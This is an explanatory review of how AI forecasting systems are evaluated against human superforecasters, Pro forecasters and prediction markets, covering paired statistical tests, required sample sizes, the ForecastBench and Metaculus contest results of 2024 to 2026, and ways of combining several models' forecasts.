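Someone who has to act on a forecast wants the best one available. If a free crowd forecast scores 0.15 and a model scores 0.17, where lower is better, the user has no reason to rely on the model alone, even if it took 50 people to produce the crowd's forecast. When there is no crowd forecast, a less accurate model can still be useful. A company that wants to know whether a supplier will deliver on time is unlikely to find a prediction market on the question, so the alternative to a model may be one employee's guess.

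FutureSearch instead defends the high bar by pointing out that a few individual forecasters perform about as well as the crowd, and that the developers had claimed to match or beat it.

The model's forecast is often an aggregate too. Halawi and colleagues' system combined six forecasts for each question, and Lu combined five runs of each model. Runs of one model are likely to share mistakes, so averaging them probably helps less than averaging forecasts from the same number of people.

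The crowd should get the same statistical help as the model. If developers use past questions to recalibrate their model, they should recalibrate the crowd in the same way. In Bansak's data on reoffending, recalibrating the crowd would have closed most of its gap with the regression.

### How many questions are enough?

If the model and the crowd answer the same questions, the right test is paired. It takes the model's Brier score minus the crowd's on each question and averages the differences. With *N* independent questions, the standard error of this average is *s*/√*N*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the differences.

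Pairing helps because a surprising outcome usually hurts both sides, and the subtraction removes most of that shared error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work showing that it can make a test several times more powerful. Suppose each side's scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.72. The differences then have a standard deviation of 0.15, and for a gap of 0.01 to be significant at the 5% level, the test needs

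*N* = (1.96 × 0.15 / 0.01)² ≈ 860 questions.

If the model and the crowd had answered separate sets of questions, each set would need about 3,070.

860 questions give only a 50% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.01, because the measured gap will fall below 0.01 about half the time. An 80% chance requires about 1,770 questions, calculated with 2.80 in place of 1.96.

The next table applies the same assumptions to some of the 2024 tests.

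| Test | Questions | Smallest significant gap | Gap with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoenegger and colleagues | 31 | 0.053 | 0.075 |
| Phan and colleagues | 177 | 0.022 | 0.032 |
| Halawi's rerun of their bot | 324 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| Halawi and colleagues | 914 | 0.010 | 0.014 |

The crowd's leads of 0.03 over Halawi and colleagues' system and 0.054 in the rerun are too large to attribute to chance. But a tie on 177 questions could easily occur even if one side were really better by 0.02.

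A test that finds no significant difference between two forecasters does not show that they are equally good. To show that, researchers have to decide how small a gap counts as equal. Schoenegger and colleagues, who compared a crowd of 12 models with a human crowd, chose 0.081. FutureSearch points out that this margin was generous. The human crowd scored 0.19, so a forecaster who scored 0.27 would have counted as its equal, even though always answering 50% gets a better score, 0.25.

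All these numbers hold only if the questions are independent. If several depend on the same election, one surprise can decide them all. Suppose the questions come in groups of five, and the score differences within a group have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of the average then rises by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, and the test needs about 1,560 questions instead of 860. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for standard errors that allow for such clusters.

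Repeated forecasts of the same question do not count as separate questions. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a statistics package, treating repeated samples as independent makes the standard error too small. Halawi and colleagues acknowledge that their own standard errors are probably too small for a similar reason. The problem seems to be common, since *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding that typical evaluations of language models understate their standard errors by 40% to 60%. At 50%, the true standard error is twice the reported one, and a test needs four times as many questions to reach the reported precision.

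Linked questions also reward gambling. Suppose every question in a contest depends on an election that either side is equally likely to win. An honest forecaster says 0.5 throughout and scores 0.25. A gambler who bets on one side with 90% confidence scores 0.01 half the time and 0.81 the other half. The gambler does much worse on average but has a 50% chance of finishing first. With dozens of models in a contest, the leader may simply have guessed the election correctly. Paleka and colleagues recommend repeating the test over separate periods, with forecasts made from different starting dates.

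### Does the model know something the crowd does not?

A model can lose to the crowd and still improve its forecast. Suppose two events both happen:

| | First event | Second event | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| Model | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.185 |
| Average of the two | 0.65 | 0.7 | 0.106 |

The model is worse than the crowd overall, but it was right to be more confident about the second event. In general, if the model gets weight *w* and the crowd 1 − *w*, the combined forecast has a Brier score of

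(1 − *w*) × crowd's score + *w* × model's score − *w*(1 − *w*)*D*,

where *D* is the average squared gap between their forecasts. Some small weight on the model will help as long as its score is worse than the crowd's by less than *D*. In the example the model is worse by 0.055 and *D* is 0.205.

Halawi and colleagues' system also met this condition. A weighted average that gave the crowd four times the system's weight scored 0.146, better than the crowd's 0.149. This implies a *D* of about 0.056, which is larger than the 0.03 by which the system alone trailed the crowd.

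A better score for the average does not prove that the model knows anything. If the crowd is overconfident, averaging its forecasts with a constant 0.5 could also improve them. Added information is the improvement that remains after allowing for this. To measure it, fit a logistic regression of the outcomes on both forecasts, with L again standing for log-odds:

L(probability of yes) = *α* + *β* × L(crowd) + *γ* × L(model)

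A second fit of the regression omits the model's term. The model's added information is the gain in average logarithmic score from including that term. Because the first two terms recalibrate the crowd's forecast, the gain reflects only the model's ability to distinguish questions to which the crowd gives the same forecast. Two events are far too few to fit such a regression, so the example shows only why averaging can help.

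Adding a variable to a regression never worsens its fit to the same data. With *N* questions, even a useless forecast will appear to improve the fit by about 1/(2*N*) on average, or 0.01 with 50 questions. Researchers can subtract this amount or measure the gain on questions left out of the fit.

Unlike a Brier score, the test detects copying. A model with web access may find the market price and repeat it, or the researchers may supply it. A model that copies the price exactly gets the same score as the market but adds no information. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

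Paleka and colleagues propose measuring a model's edge over the crowd. But if all the models answer the same questions, subtracting the crowd's Brier score changes every model's score by the same amount. The ranking stays the same, so the model that best copies the crowd can still come first.

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the forecasting company Vaticinus Research, applied the regression to 25 rounds of ForecastBench questions from July 2024 to May 2026. After correction for small samples, the models added about 0.001 to the average logarithmic score, with no sign of an increase over the two years. Superforecasters added about 0.09, but that figure comes from one round with 23 people and 56 market questions.

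The near-zero result is an average over hundreds of model and prompt combinations, so the best forecasting systems could still add useful information. Systems from outside teams, some of which searched the live web, added 0.004, although most of that came from one round. The measure is also too noisy to rank individual models. When Vaticinus ranked them on random halves of the questions, the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.09, compared with 0.87 for rankings by Brier score.

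The right measure depends on which forecasts the user already has. Someone who will rely on a single forecast should choose the one with the best Brier score, even if it copies the market. But if they can already see the market price, a copy adds nothing, and a less accurate model that makes different mistakes may be more useful.

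## Language models against human forecasters, 2024 to 2026

Two long-running contests test language models against skilled human forecasters on events that have not happened yet, so no model can have read about the outcome. In ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the best systems have roughly caught up with a group of superforecasters from 2024. In the other contest, run by Metaculus, bots answer the same questions as a team of Pro forecasters, people with strong records whom Metaculus hires as a human benchmark. The Pro forecasters' lead over the bots has almost disappeared.

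### How ForecastBench works

Every two weeks ForecastBench sets 500 yes-or-no questions, which *How well can large language models predict the future* divides into two kinds:

- Dataset questions are written by a program from data series. One asks whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh will still hold a certain world record on a given date.
- Market questions come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One asks whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030.

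There are 250 of each, and the two average scores count equally towards the overall score.

ForecastBench's main ranking is the tournament leaderboard, where developers can use search, other tools and several models at once. On market questions, ForecastBench also shows forecasters the market price from about ten days before the forecasts are due. A separate baseline leaderboard ranks models that have no tools or market prices.

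ForecastBench's human scores come from a single round on July 21, 2024, when 39 superforecasters gave their forecasts. The benchmark uses their median forecast for each question. By August 2026, 57 of their 90 market questions had resolved. Today's systems did not exist in July 2024 and have answered only later questions, so ForecastBench has to adjust for differences in question difficulty.

### Adjusting for difficulty

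ForecastBench measures the difficulty of a market question by the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due, and subtracts this from the forecaster's own squared error. A negative adjusted score means the forecaster did better than the market. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 on their 57 resolved market questions and the market had 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173.

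Dataset questions have no market price, so ForecastBench instead fits an equation in which each squared error is the sum of an effect for the forecaster, an effect for the question and some noise. Models that took part in several rounds make it possible to compare forecasters who answered different questions. Suppose the superforecasters beat an old model by 0.04 in average squared error in 2024, and a new model beats that old model by 0.03 in 2026. The new model is then about 0.01 behind the superforecasters, although they never answered the same question.

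This works only if the old model is as good in 2026 as it was in 2024. If its knowledge has become outdated, beating it by 0.03 is easier, and the comparison overstates the new model's skill. ForecastBench therefore stops using a model to estimate difficulty a year after its training cutoff.

Since March 2026 the leaderboard has converted these scores to a Brier Index:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

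A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always says 50% scores 50. To get a market index, ForecastBench adds the market's average Brier score over the whole pool of questions, which was 0.0769 in August 2026, to the forecaster's score. For the superforecasters, that gives −0.0173 + 0.0769 = 0.0596. The square root is 0.244, so their index is 75.6.

### From a clear gap to parity

In October 2025 the superforecasters led the overall ranking with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, and GPT-4, released two years earlier, scored 0.131. The Forecasting Research Institute estimated that the best models' scores were improving by 0.016 a year and would match the superforecasters' in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The median forecast of members of the public had dropped from second place to 22nd in a year.

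GPT-4.5 was a poor guide to progress on market questions because it mostly gave the market price it was shown or a number close to it. It matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and its forecasts differed from the price by a median of half a percentage point.

In April 2026 the superforecasters were still well ahead of the best AI system on market questions, with an index of 80.3 against 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. AI systems matched them on dataset questions in May.

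On July 16, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall. The best of these, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. It was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

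For each system, the institute tested the hypothesis that the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate overall. The one-sided p-value is the probability that the superforecasters would lead by at least as much as they did if that hypothesis were true.

| System | p-value |
|---|---|
| Cassi AI | 0.41 |
| xAI, two entries | 0.16 and 0.15 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.14 |

None of these p-values is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but that doesn't show that the models are as good as the superforecasters. A p-value of 0.14 is still weak evidence that the superforecasters are better, and only Cassi's result looks much like a tie.

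The institute warned that the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation from 2024 that becomes less reliable with time, that rankings may change as more questions resolve, and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. It promised a new superforecaster round for fall 2026 but does not appear to have published any results from it by early December. The ForecastBench evidence was still the July post when the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* on November 19 that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional forecasting questions.

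### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the tournament research on superforecasters, disputed the announcement a week later. It has a commercial interest in the dispute because it sells superforecasters' forecasts to governments and businesses, but its objections can be checked.

The main objection is that AI systems improve every month while the human score is fixed. The superforecasters' skill may not have changed much since 2024, so the age of their forecasts is not in itself a problem, but the adjustment assumes that beating the market by 0.017 was as hard in 2024 as it is now. If prices have become more accurate, perhaps because bots trade on them, the same margin takes more skill today and the adjustment is unfair to the AI systems, whereas it is unfair to the superforecasters if the newer questions come from markets with less trading. Having superforecasters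 and AI systems forecast the same new questions would avoid this problem.

Good Judgment also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. About eight people answered each question, whereas the company normally uses at least 16, who discuss the question and revise their answers. These differences matter if the benchmark is meant to be the best forecast people can produce. In the Good Judgment Project, weighting and extremizing improved the superforecasters' Brier score by 6% over a simple mean. If the same improvement were possible here, their score on the 57 market questions would fall from 0.083 to 0.078, 0.022 better than the market. Cassi beat the market by the same margin, so a better aggregation rule alone might have erased its lead over the superforecasters.

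The choice of questions is harder to assess. Good Judgment points out that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, could just as well be dataset questions. It also notes that developers now know the templates and sources behind the dataset questions, which the superforecasters saw for the first time in 2024. Both points give reason to doubt that parity would extend to the unusual political questions that the company's clients ask. Good Judgment writes that language models have not equalled its superforecasters in client work either, but acknowledges that the sample is small.

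Its last objection is that GPT-4.5 had copied the price it was shown, and the July post did not check whether the new leaders were doing something similar.

### The Financial Times test

In July 2026 the Financial Times compared an AI forecasting system with the market and with superforecasters on US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions. The comparison was a backtest starting in November 2024, with controls to keep the AI from knowing the outcomes. By Good Judgment's account, the AI did about as well as the market.

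A possible explanation is that the AI relied heavily on market-based trackers, according to its written reasoning for the April 2026 meeting. Before the September 2025 meeting, it had listed two of these trackers as its starting points: Polymarket and a tool that calculates probabilities from futures prices.

The superforecasters did better in September 2025, when the Fed cut rates. They had put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI dropped below 90% for a time. The extra confidence improved their score only slightly, since a forecast of 100% has a squared error of 0 and a forecast of 92% has 0.0064. If the Fed had not cut, the errors would have been 1 and 0.85.

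The Fed makes eight scheduled decisions a year, so the test covers only about 14. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* offers some support from a longer record, quoting an earlier Financial Times article which found that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than futures markets on Fed decisions in 2024 and 2025. But the two periods overlap, and nearly all the decisions concern one committee during one stretch of economic history. The results are decent evidence that superforecasters could improve on this market, but weak evidence about forecasting in general.

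### What copying the price would score

Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous forum author, calculated in *The Copier Line* how well a forecaster would score on ForecastBench by submitting the shown price unchanged. After the difficulty adjustment, submitting the market price from the due date would score exactly zero. The shown price is ten days older and a little less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0843 on 3,175 resolved questions, against 0.0767 for the newer price. Copying it would therefore score 0.0076 worse.

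These are the results on market questions as of August 2026. The middle column shows the Brier score minus the market's, so lower is better.

| Forecaster | Compared with the market | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi's best entry | −0.022 | 76.6 |
| Superforecaster median | −0.017 | 75.6 |
| Market price on the due date | 0 | 72.26 |
| Shown price, copied | +0.008 | 70.93 |
| ForecastBench's own models, with the shown price | +0.025 | 68.1 |
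| ForecastBench's own models, without it | +0.158 | 51.5 |
| Always 50% | +0.173 | 50 |

The last few rows show how much of a good score can come from the market price. ForecastBench ran its own models on the same questions with and without the price. They did barely better than always answering 50% when they weren't given it. Seeing the price raised their scores by about 16 points, but submitting it unchanged as the forecast would have scored higher still.

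Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 scored no better than copying the market price would have. Some of the stronger entries also stayed very close to that price. One anonymous system in the top 30 was within half a percentage point of it on 67% of its forecasts. This does not prove that the system copied the market, because an independent forecaster will often agree with an accurate market, especially when half the questions have prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%.

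The superforecasters also had the market price, and some used it. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

### Does anyone beat the market?

Dominus also tested 527 forecasters that each had at least 50 resolved market questions. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better.

Dominus describes these 442 as losing to the price they were shown, but the test compared them with the newer price from the due date. A forecaster that copied the shown price would trail the newer price by 0.0076 and could count as a significant loser after enough questions. The 527 also include many old and simple models. The figure of 442 is therefore a poor measure of what current systems can do, and the absence of any significant winner is more informative.

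Two forecasters beat the market significantly, but only before the correction. Cassi's entry beat it by 0.0220 (95% interval 0.0055 to 0.0403) and the superforecasters by 0.0173 (0.0016 to 0.0354). About 90 of the 527 forecasters were not clearly worse than the market. If none of those 90 had a real advantage, about two would still beat it significantly by chance, the same number that did.

Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi should be judged without the correction because other people had singled them out earlier. This is convincing for the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi, which the Forecasting Research Institute singled out because it topped the leaderboard. Much of the data behind that ranking is also in the test, and the highest of several hundred scores was probably partly due to luck.

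*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* compares forecasting systems with the market on the same questions. In this backtest, the computer scientist Kevin Murphy (2026) gave a new system and three earlier leaders from ForecastBench search tools and the market price. On 200 market questions, the price alone had an index of 81.5. Murphy's system scored 83.8 and an earlier version of Cassi's system scored 82.0, but neither lead over the price was significant. The other two systems, which had each answered only half the questions, scored slightly below the price. Murphy's system significantly beat a simple baseline overall, mostly because of the dataset questions, where the baseline used only a base rate.

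*AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench but slightly less accurate than the market on 1,610 questions from heavily traded prediction markets. Its forecasts still contained some information that the market price did not, since combining the two was more accurate than using the price alone.

Matching superforecasters and beating the market are separate claims. The superforecasters' lead over the market is based on 57 questions. If that lead were luck, a system could match them without beating the market. A system could also beat the prices on ForecastBench, some of which come from small markets, and still lose to the price in a market where many people trade real money.

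### Why the leaderboard moved

The superforecasters' market index fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although they had not made a new forecast in two years. The reason is the rescaling. The market did worse on the questions that resolved in between, so the average that ForecastBench adds to everybody's score rose by 37%. Removing that average gives a clearer view of who improved:

| | April 2026 | August 2026 |
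|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, index | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Best AI system, index | 75.8 | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters, compared with the market | −0.017 | −0.017 |
| Best AI system, compared with the market | +0.002 | −0.022 |

On the measured scores, the best AI system went from slightly behind the market to clearly ahead of it, although its index rose by less than a point. The whole change in the ranking came from the AI side, so the fall in the superforecasters' index does not mean that they got worse.

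Cassi is now ahead of the superforecasters by 0.005 on market questions. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the published intervals imply a 95% interval for that gap running from about 0.02 in the superforecasters' favour to about 0.03 in Cassi's. This interval is too wide to distinguish a tie from a lead as large as the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters overall in 2025.

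### Bots against Pro forecasters on Metaculus

Metaculus avoids several of these problems by having people and bots answer the same questions at nearly the same time. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* explains how the contest worked in early 2026:

- 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, and ten Pro forecasters answered a random 99 of these.
- The Pros had three days for each question. They could see one another's forecasts and discuss them.
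- The bots answered in the last hour and a half of that period.
- Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts, so the bots could not copy them.
- The bot team consisted of the ten bots with the best results on the other 198 questions, which keeps luck on the shared questions from deciding who was on the team.

For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. The head-to-head score on a question is

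100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability),

using the probabilities that the two teams gave to the actual outcome. If the bots say 60%, the Pros say 70% and the event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.6/0.7) = −15. If it does not happen, they score 100 × ln(0.4/0.3) = +29. Zero means that the teams did equally well.

This design addresses Good Judgment's complaints about an old baseline and people working alone. But it gives the bots a small timing advantage, because they forecast at the end and can use news that a Pro who answered on the first day and did not update would have missed.

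The scores so far are listed below. The summer interval is calculated from the p-value of 0.935 reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
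| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.0 |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome 18% less probability than the Pros did, for example 57% instead of 70%. At −1.25, the difference is about 1%.

The bots showed no sign of catching up in the first year, even though their models were improving. The intervals are so wide that the true gap could have stayed at about 15 points throughout. The change between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is much too large to be noise, since the two intervals are far apart. But we can learn almost nothing from the further change from −1.25 to −0.26.

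Better models are one likely cause. The ten best-placed outside developers who answered a Metaculus survey all used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or a later version. The software around the models seems to have improved too. Metaculus enters simple bots that search the news and then give a model one standard prompt. One of these bots finished in the top ten in each of the four seasons up to mid-2025, but the best of them came 14th in fall 2025 and 18th in spring 2026.

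### Results on yes-or-no questions

Only 63 of the 99 shared questions in spring were yes-or-no questions. On those the bots scored −2.51, compared with −14.8 in Q2 2025. They also did worse than the Pros on multiple-choice questions, at −5.02, but better on numeric questions, at +3.47. The overall near tie is therefore partly due to the bots' good results on numeric questions, which ForecastBench doesn't include. Metaculus advises against reading much into these differences because there were so few questions of each kind.

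The Pros also did better than the bots on 64% of the 99 questions. If each side had been equally likely to win each question, a result this lopsided in the Pros' favour would happen less than 1% of the time. But the average scores were almost level, because the bots tended to win by larger margins.

This could happen if the Pros were slightly too confident. Suppose one team gives a 90% chance to each of ten similar events and another gives 85%. The first team scores slightly better on each event that happens and worse by a larger margin on each that doesn't. Its average score is better if nine events happen but worse if eight do. It wins more questions in both cases, so the average of a proper score measures accuracy better than a count of wins.

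### Why this is not yet proof of equality

The spring result had a one-sided p-value of 0.247, and summer's two-sided p-value was 0.935. Neither shows that the teams are equal, because about 100 questions are too few to detect a small gap. In spring the scores on individual questions had a standard deviation of about 18. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 1.25 points, Metaculus would need

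(2.80 × 18.2 / 1.25)² ≈ 1,660 questions,

or about 17 times as many as it used.

The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score but less precise. Its interval runs from a Pro lead of more than six points to a bot lead of six.

Combining the two seasons gives a firmer answer. If the true gap was the same in both, and each season is weighted by its precision, the estimate is −1.0, with a 95% interval from about −4.1 to 2.1. This rules out a gap of more than five points in either direction, including one like the 20 points of 2025, but not a gap of three points in favour of the Pros. Whether a three-point gap counts as equal depends on what the forecasts are for. It means giving the actual outcome about 3% less probability, such as 68% instead of 70%, which would change few decisions.

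### Individual rankings

Metaculus also ranks bots and Pros together as individuals. In spring, nine of the ten Pros finished above the best bot, GreeneiBot2, which came tenth. Another bot finished just ahead of the last Pro. In summer, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten.

People do better in these rankings than in the team scores. One explanation is that the Pros could see and discuss one another's forecasts, while the bots worked without seeing each other's. Each Pro's forecast may therefore already include much of what the other nine knew, so combining ten forecasts would help the bots more. In spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the Pro team, worse than the bot team's −1.25.

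Metaculus ranks forecasters by their total score over all the questions, so skipping one usually lowers the total. The bot Preseen-Chestnut answered only 71 of the 99 questions in spring and finished 15th. Its average score was the fifth best, but the interval around that score was so wide that the bot may just have been lucky.

### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a public contest in which people and bots forecast about 50 questions a season. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* concluded that people and AI were realistically in a statistical tie.

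In the summer Cup, bots held five of the top ten places on August 20, while the contest was still running. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, gives the leaders on that date:

| Place | Forecaster | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | laertes (bot) | 661 |
| 2 | benshindel | 621 |
| 3 | Hippopotamus_bartholomeus | 588 |
| 4 | cassi (bot) | 557 |
| 5 | manticAI (bot) | 533 |

De Neufville works with Preseen, but had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He now thinks their main advantage is how much research they can do. For one Cup question, Preseen's bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. He estimates that a language model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week.

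High finishes in the Cup are weaker evidence than results in the Pro contests. The Cup has 50 questions and over a thousand entrants, so winning takes luck as well as skill, and the people who finish near the top in one season are not necessarily the best forecasters available. De Neufville compares the results to exhibition matches.

An ordinary model with a simple prompt does much worse in the Cup than the specialised bots. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots, built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, came 33rd of 1,130 in spring. Many entrants answer only a few questions, however, and among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of them, 33rd place is below the middle. Alexander estimated in November that general-purpose models were about six months behind the specialised systems and would match top human forecasters by the end of the year. The fall Cup, which ends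 on January 1, 2027, will be an early test of that forecast.

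## Crowds of models and mixtures of people and models

Averaging improves a crowd's forecast because its members make different mistakes. Language models learn from much of the same text, so averaging their forecasts may help less than averaging people's.

In the first well-known test, *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), Schoenegger and colleagues compared the median forecast of 12 language models with the forecast of a crowd of 925 people on 31 yes-or-no questions from a live tournament. The result was encouraging, with no statistically significant difference in accuracy. Douven notes that leakage could not have helped the models because the questions were still open.

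But 31 questions are too few to show that the two crowds were about equally good. The human crowd's Brier score was 0.19, and a gap of about 0.05 in either direction could have gone undetected. The study also used only the median, so it couldn't show whether another aggregation rule would have done better.

### Fifteen models on market questions

Douven tested 15 models and several ways of combining them on 254 yes-or-no questions from the play-money market Manifold. Each question had at least 75 traders and resolved between June 2024 and March 2026. The models ranged from Mistral 7B, which is small enough to run on a personal computer, to Claude Opus 4.6. They could not search for news and were instructed to think only briefly.

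The most informative results come from the 94 questions that resolved after September 1, 2025, by which time all the models' training data had ended. Douven used 160 earlier questions to fit two rules for combining the models' forecasts. He fit a logistic regression, which gives each model a fixed weight, and a small neural network, in which one model's influence can depend on what the others forecast.

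| Forecast, 94 later questions | Brier score | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the models | 0.343 | | |
| Simple mean of the models | 0.313 | 51% | 0.50 |
| Neural network | 0.264 | 61% | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression | 0.241 | 57% | 0.63 |

Both learned rules had better Brier scores than every individual model and every simple average, and Douven concludes that crowds of models can be wise. This is true relative to the models in the crowd, but those models were very poor forecasters. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, better than all 15 models, all the simple averages and the neural network.

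The simple mean had an AUC of 0.50, so it was no better than chance at separating events that happened from those that didn't, and its confidence only added error. The regression improved on the mean's Brier score by 0.072, but replacing every forecast with 50% would have improved it by 0.063, so most of the regression's gain could have come from making the forecasts less confident.

The pattern of wins fits this explanation. The regression was closer to the outcome than the simple mean on only 46 of the 94 questions, but its wins were larger than its losses. Making an overconfident crowd's forecasts less extreme loses a little accuracy whenever the crowd was right and gains a lot when it was confidently wrong.

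There is also some evidence that the learned rules extracted real information. With 44 yes and 50 no questions, a forecaster with no skill would usually have an AUC between 0.38 and 0.62, and both rules scored slightly above that range.

### Why distinct errors earned more weight

The regression did not simply pick the best models. Douven compared the size of each model's weight with the model's accuracy ranking and found a correlation of −0.08. The size of the weight had a correlation of 0.48 with how independent the model's errors were from the rest of the crowd's. With only 15 models, that falls just short of statistical significance, so the evidence that the regression favoured distinct errors is weaker.

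Nine of the 15 weights were negative, meaning that a higher forecast from one of those models lowered the combined forecast. This can make sense. Suppose two models both overestimate the chance of events that get a lot of press, and model A also has some real insight:

| | Model A | Model B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First event | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Second event | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Going by model A alone, the first event is more likely. But if B's forecasts mostly reflect press coverage, subtracting them removes the bias that the two models share, and the second event looks more likely. Negative weights can also be an accident, since regressions often produce them when many inputs are similar and there are few cases to learn from.

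Douven also had a program search for a simple formula that imitates the neural network. The simplest useful one subtracts Claude Haiku's forecast from Gemini Pro's and converts the difference *x* to a probability with 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)). It scored 0.243 on the 94 questions, nearly as well as the regression with all 15 models. Douven takes this as a strong indication that the benefit comes from a few models whose errors complement each other.

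The formula's narrow range explains most of that score. The difference between two probabilities is always between −1 and 1, which keeps the formula's forecasts between 0.27 and 0.73, so it never gives the wrong outcome a probability above 0.73. When the two models agree, its forecast is exactly 0.5. It also had a slight advantage, because about half of the 94 questions were in the data that Douven used to find it.

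### How leakage changed the rankings

Douven's first 208 questions included many that had resolved before some models' training ended. The apparent advantage of the ten large commercial models over the five small ones depended heavily on these questions.

| Brier score of the simple mean | First 208 questions | 94 later questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ten commercial models | 0.254 | 0.312 |
| Five small models | 0.345 | 0.340 |

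The small models did about equally badly on both sets, while the commercial models got much worse. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second to ninth in the rankings, and Llama 3.1 8B, one of the small models, rose from 14th to sixth.

Leakage probably explains much of this, but not necessarily all. Zhang and Stadie found that models also do worse on later questions because their general knowledge goes out of date. Some of the reshuffling must also be noise, because 94 questions are too few for a stable ranking, as Douven acknowledges.

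Leakage is also a problem when learning weights from old questions. A model that has memorized the answers will look like a good forecaster and may get a larger weight than its accuracy on new questions justifies. Douven's 160 training questions had this flaw, which makes it more impressive that the learned rules still beat the simple mean.

### The market at the same date

The closing prices on Manifold had a Brier score of 0.098 on the 208 questions, against 0.266 for the mean of the models. Because traders could follow the news until each market closed, Douven also compared each model with the market price on the date its training data ended. The models' scores were still 1.6 to 2.6 times as high as the market's.

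This comparison is less even than it looks for the newest models. About three-quarters of the questions had already resolved by August 2025, when the training of Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended. For those questions, the "matched" price is the last price before the market closed, and the model's training data may have included the outcome, so neither the price nor the model's answer was really a forecast.

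The three GPT-5 models allow a better test because only 27 of the 208 questions had resolved by their cutoff of September 2024. These models, which had no search and little room to reason, scored between 0.33 and 0.35. The market did clearly better, scoring 0.20 on the same date. The bots' near tie with the Pro forecasters on Metaculus suggests that systems that can do research perform far better than these models did.

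Douven sees no conflict with Schoenegger and colleagues' result, because the 925 people in their study were tournament volunteers, while Manifold's traders can keep reacting to news and to one another. This explanation is plausible, but the earlier study was also too small to rule out a large gap.

### Can two weaker models match a stronger one?

Averaging the forecasts of two cheaper models may replace the strongest model when it is too expensive or unavailable. By the formula for combining forecasts, the Brier score of an equal average is the mean of the two models' scores minus a quarter of *D*, the average squared gap between their forecasts. If the two models each score 0.17 and the strongest scores 0.16, the average does at least as well as the strongest when *D* is at least 0.04, which means that the two models' forecasts typically differ by about 20 percentage points or more.

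Peng and colleagues tested this on ForecastBench with 70 language-model forecasters. They formed 16 overlapping groups whose members had all answered at least 1,000 of the same questions, counting each part of a multi-part question separately. In each group they found the best-scoring model and combined every pair of the others, 1,121 pairs in all. They learned the weights on half of the questions and tested them on the other half.

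| Rule for combining two weaker models | Groups where at least one pair matched the best model | Share of all pairs that matched it | Share of pairs that did at least as well as both members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of probabilities, learned weights | 11 of 16 | 28% | 96% |
| Weighted sum of log-odds, learned weights | 8 of 16 | 7% | 91% |
| Simple mean | 8 of 16 | 6% | 66% |

The first column reports the best of about 70 pairs per group, which Peng and colleagues identified from the test results, so someone who had to choose a pair in advance would succeed less often. The 28% in the second column is closer to what a randomly chosen pair would achieve. It was much easier to come close to the best model, and 65% of the pairs with learned weights on their probabilities scored within 5% of it.

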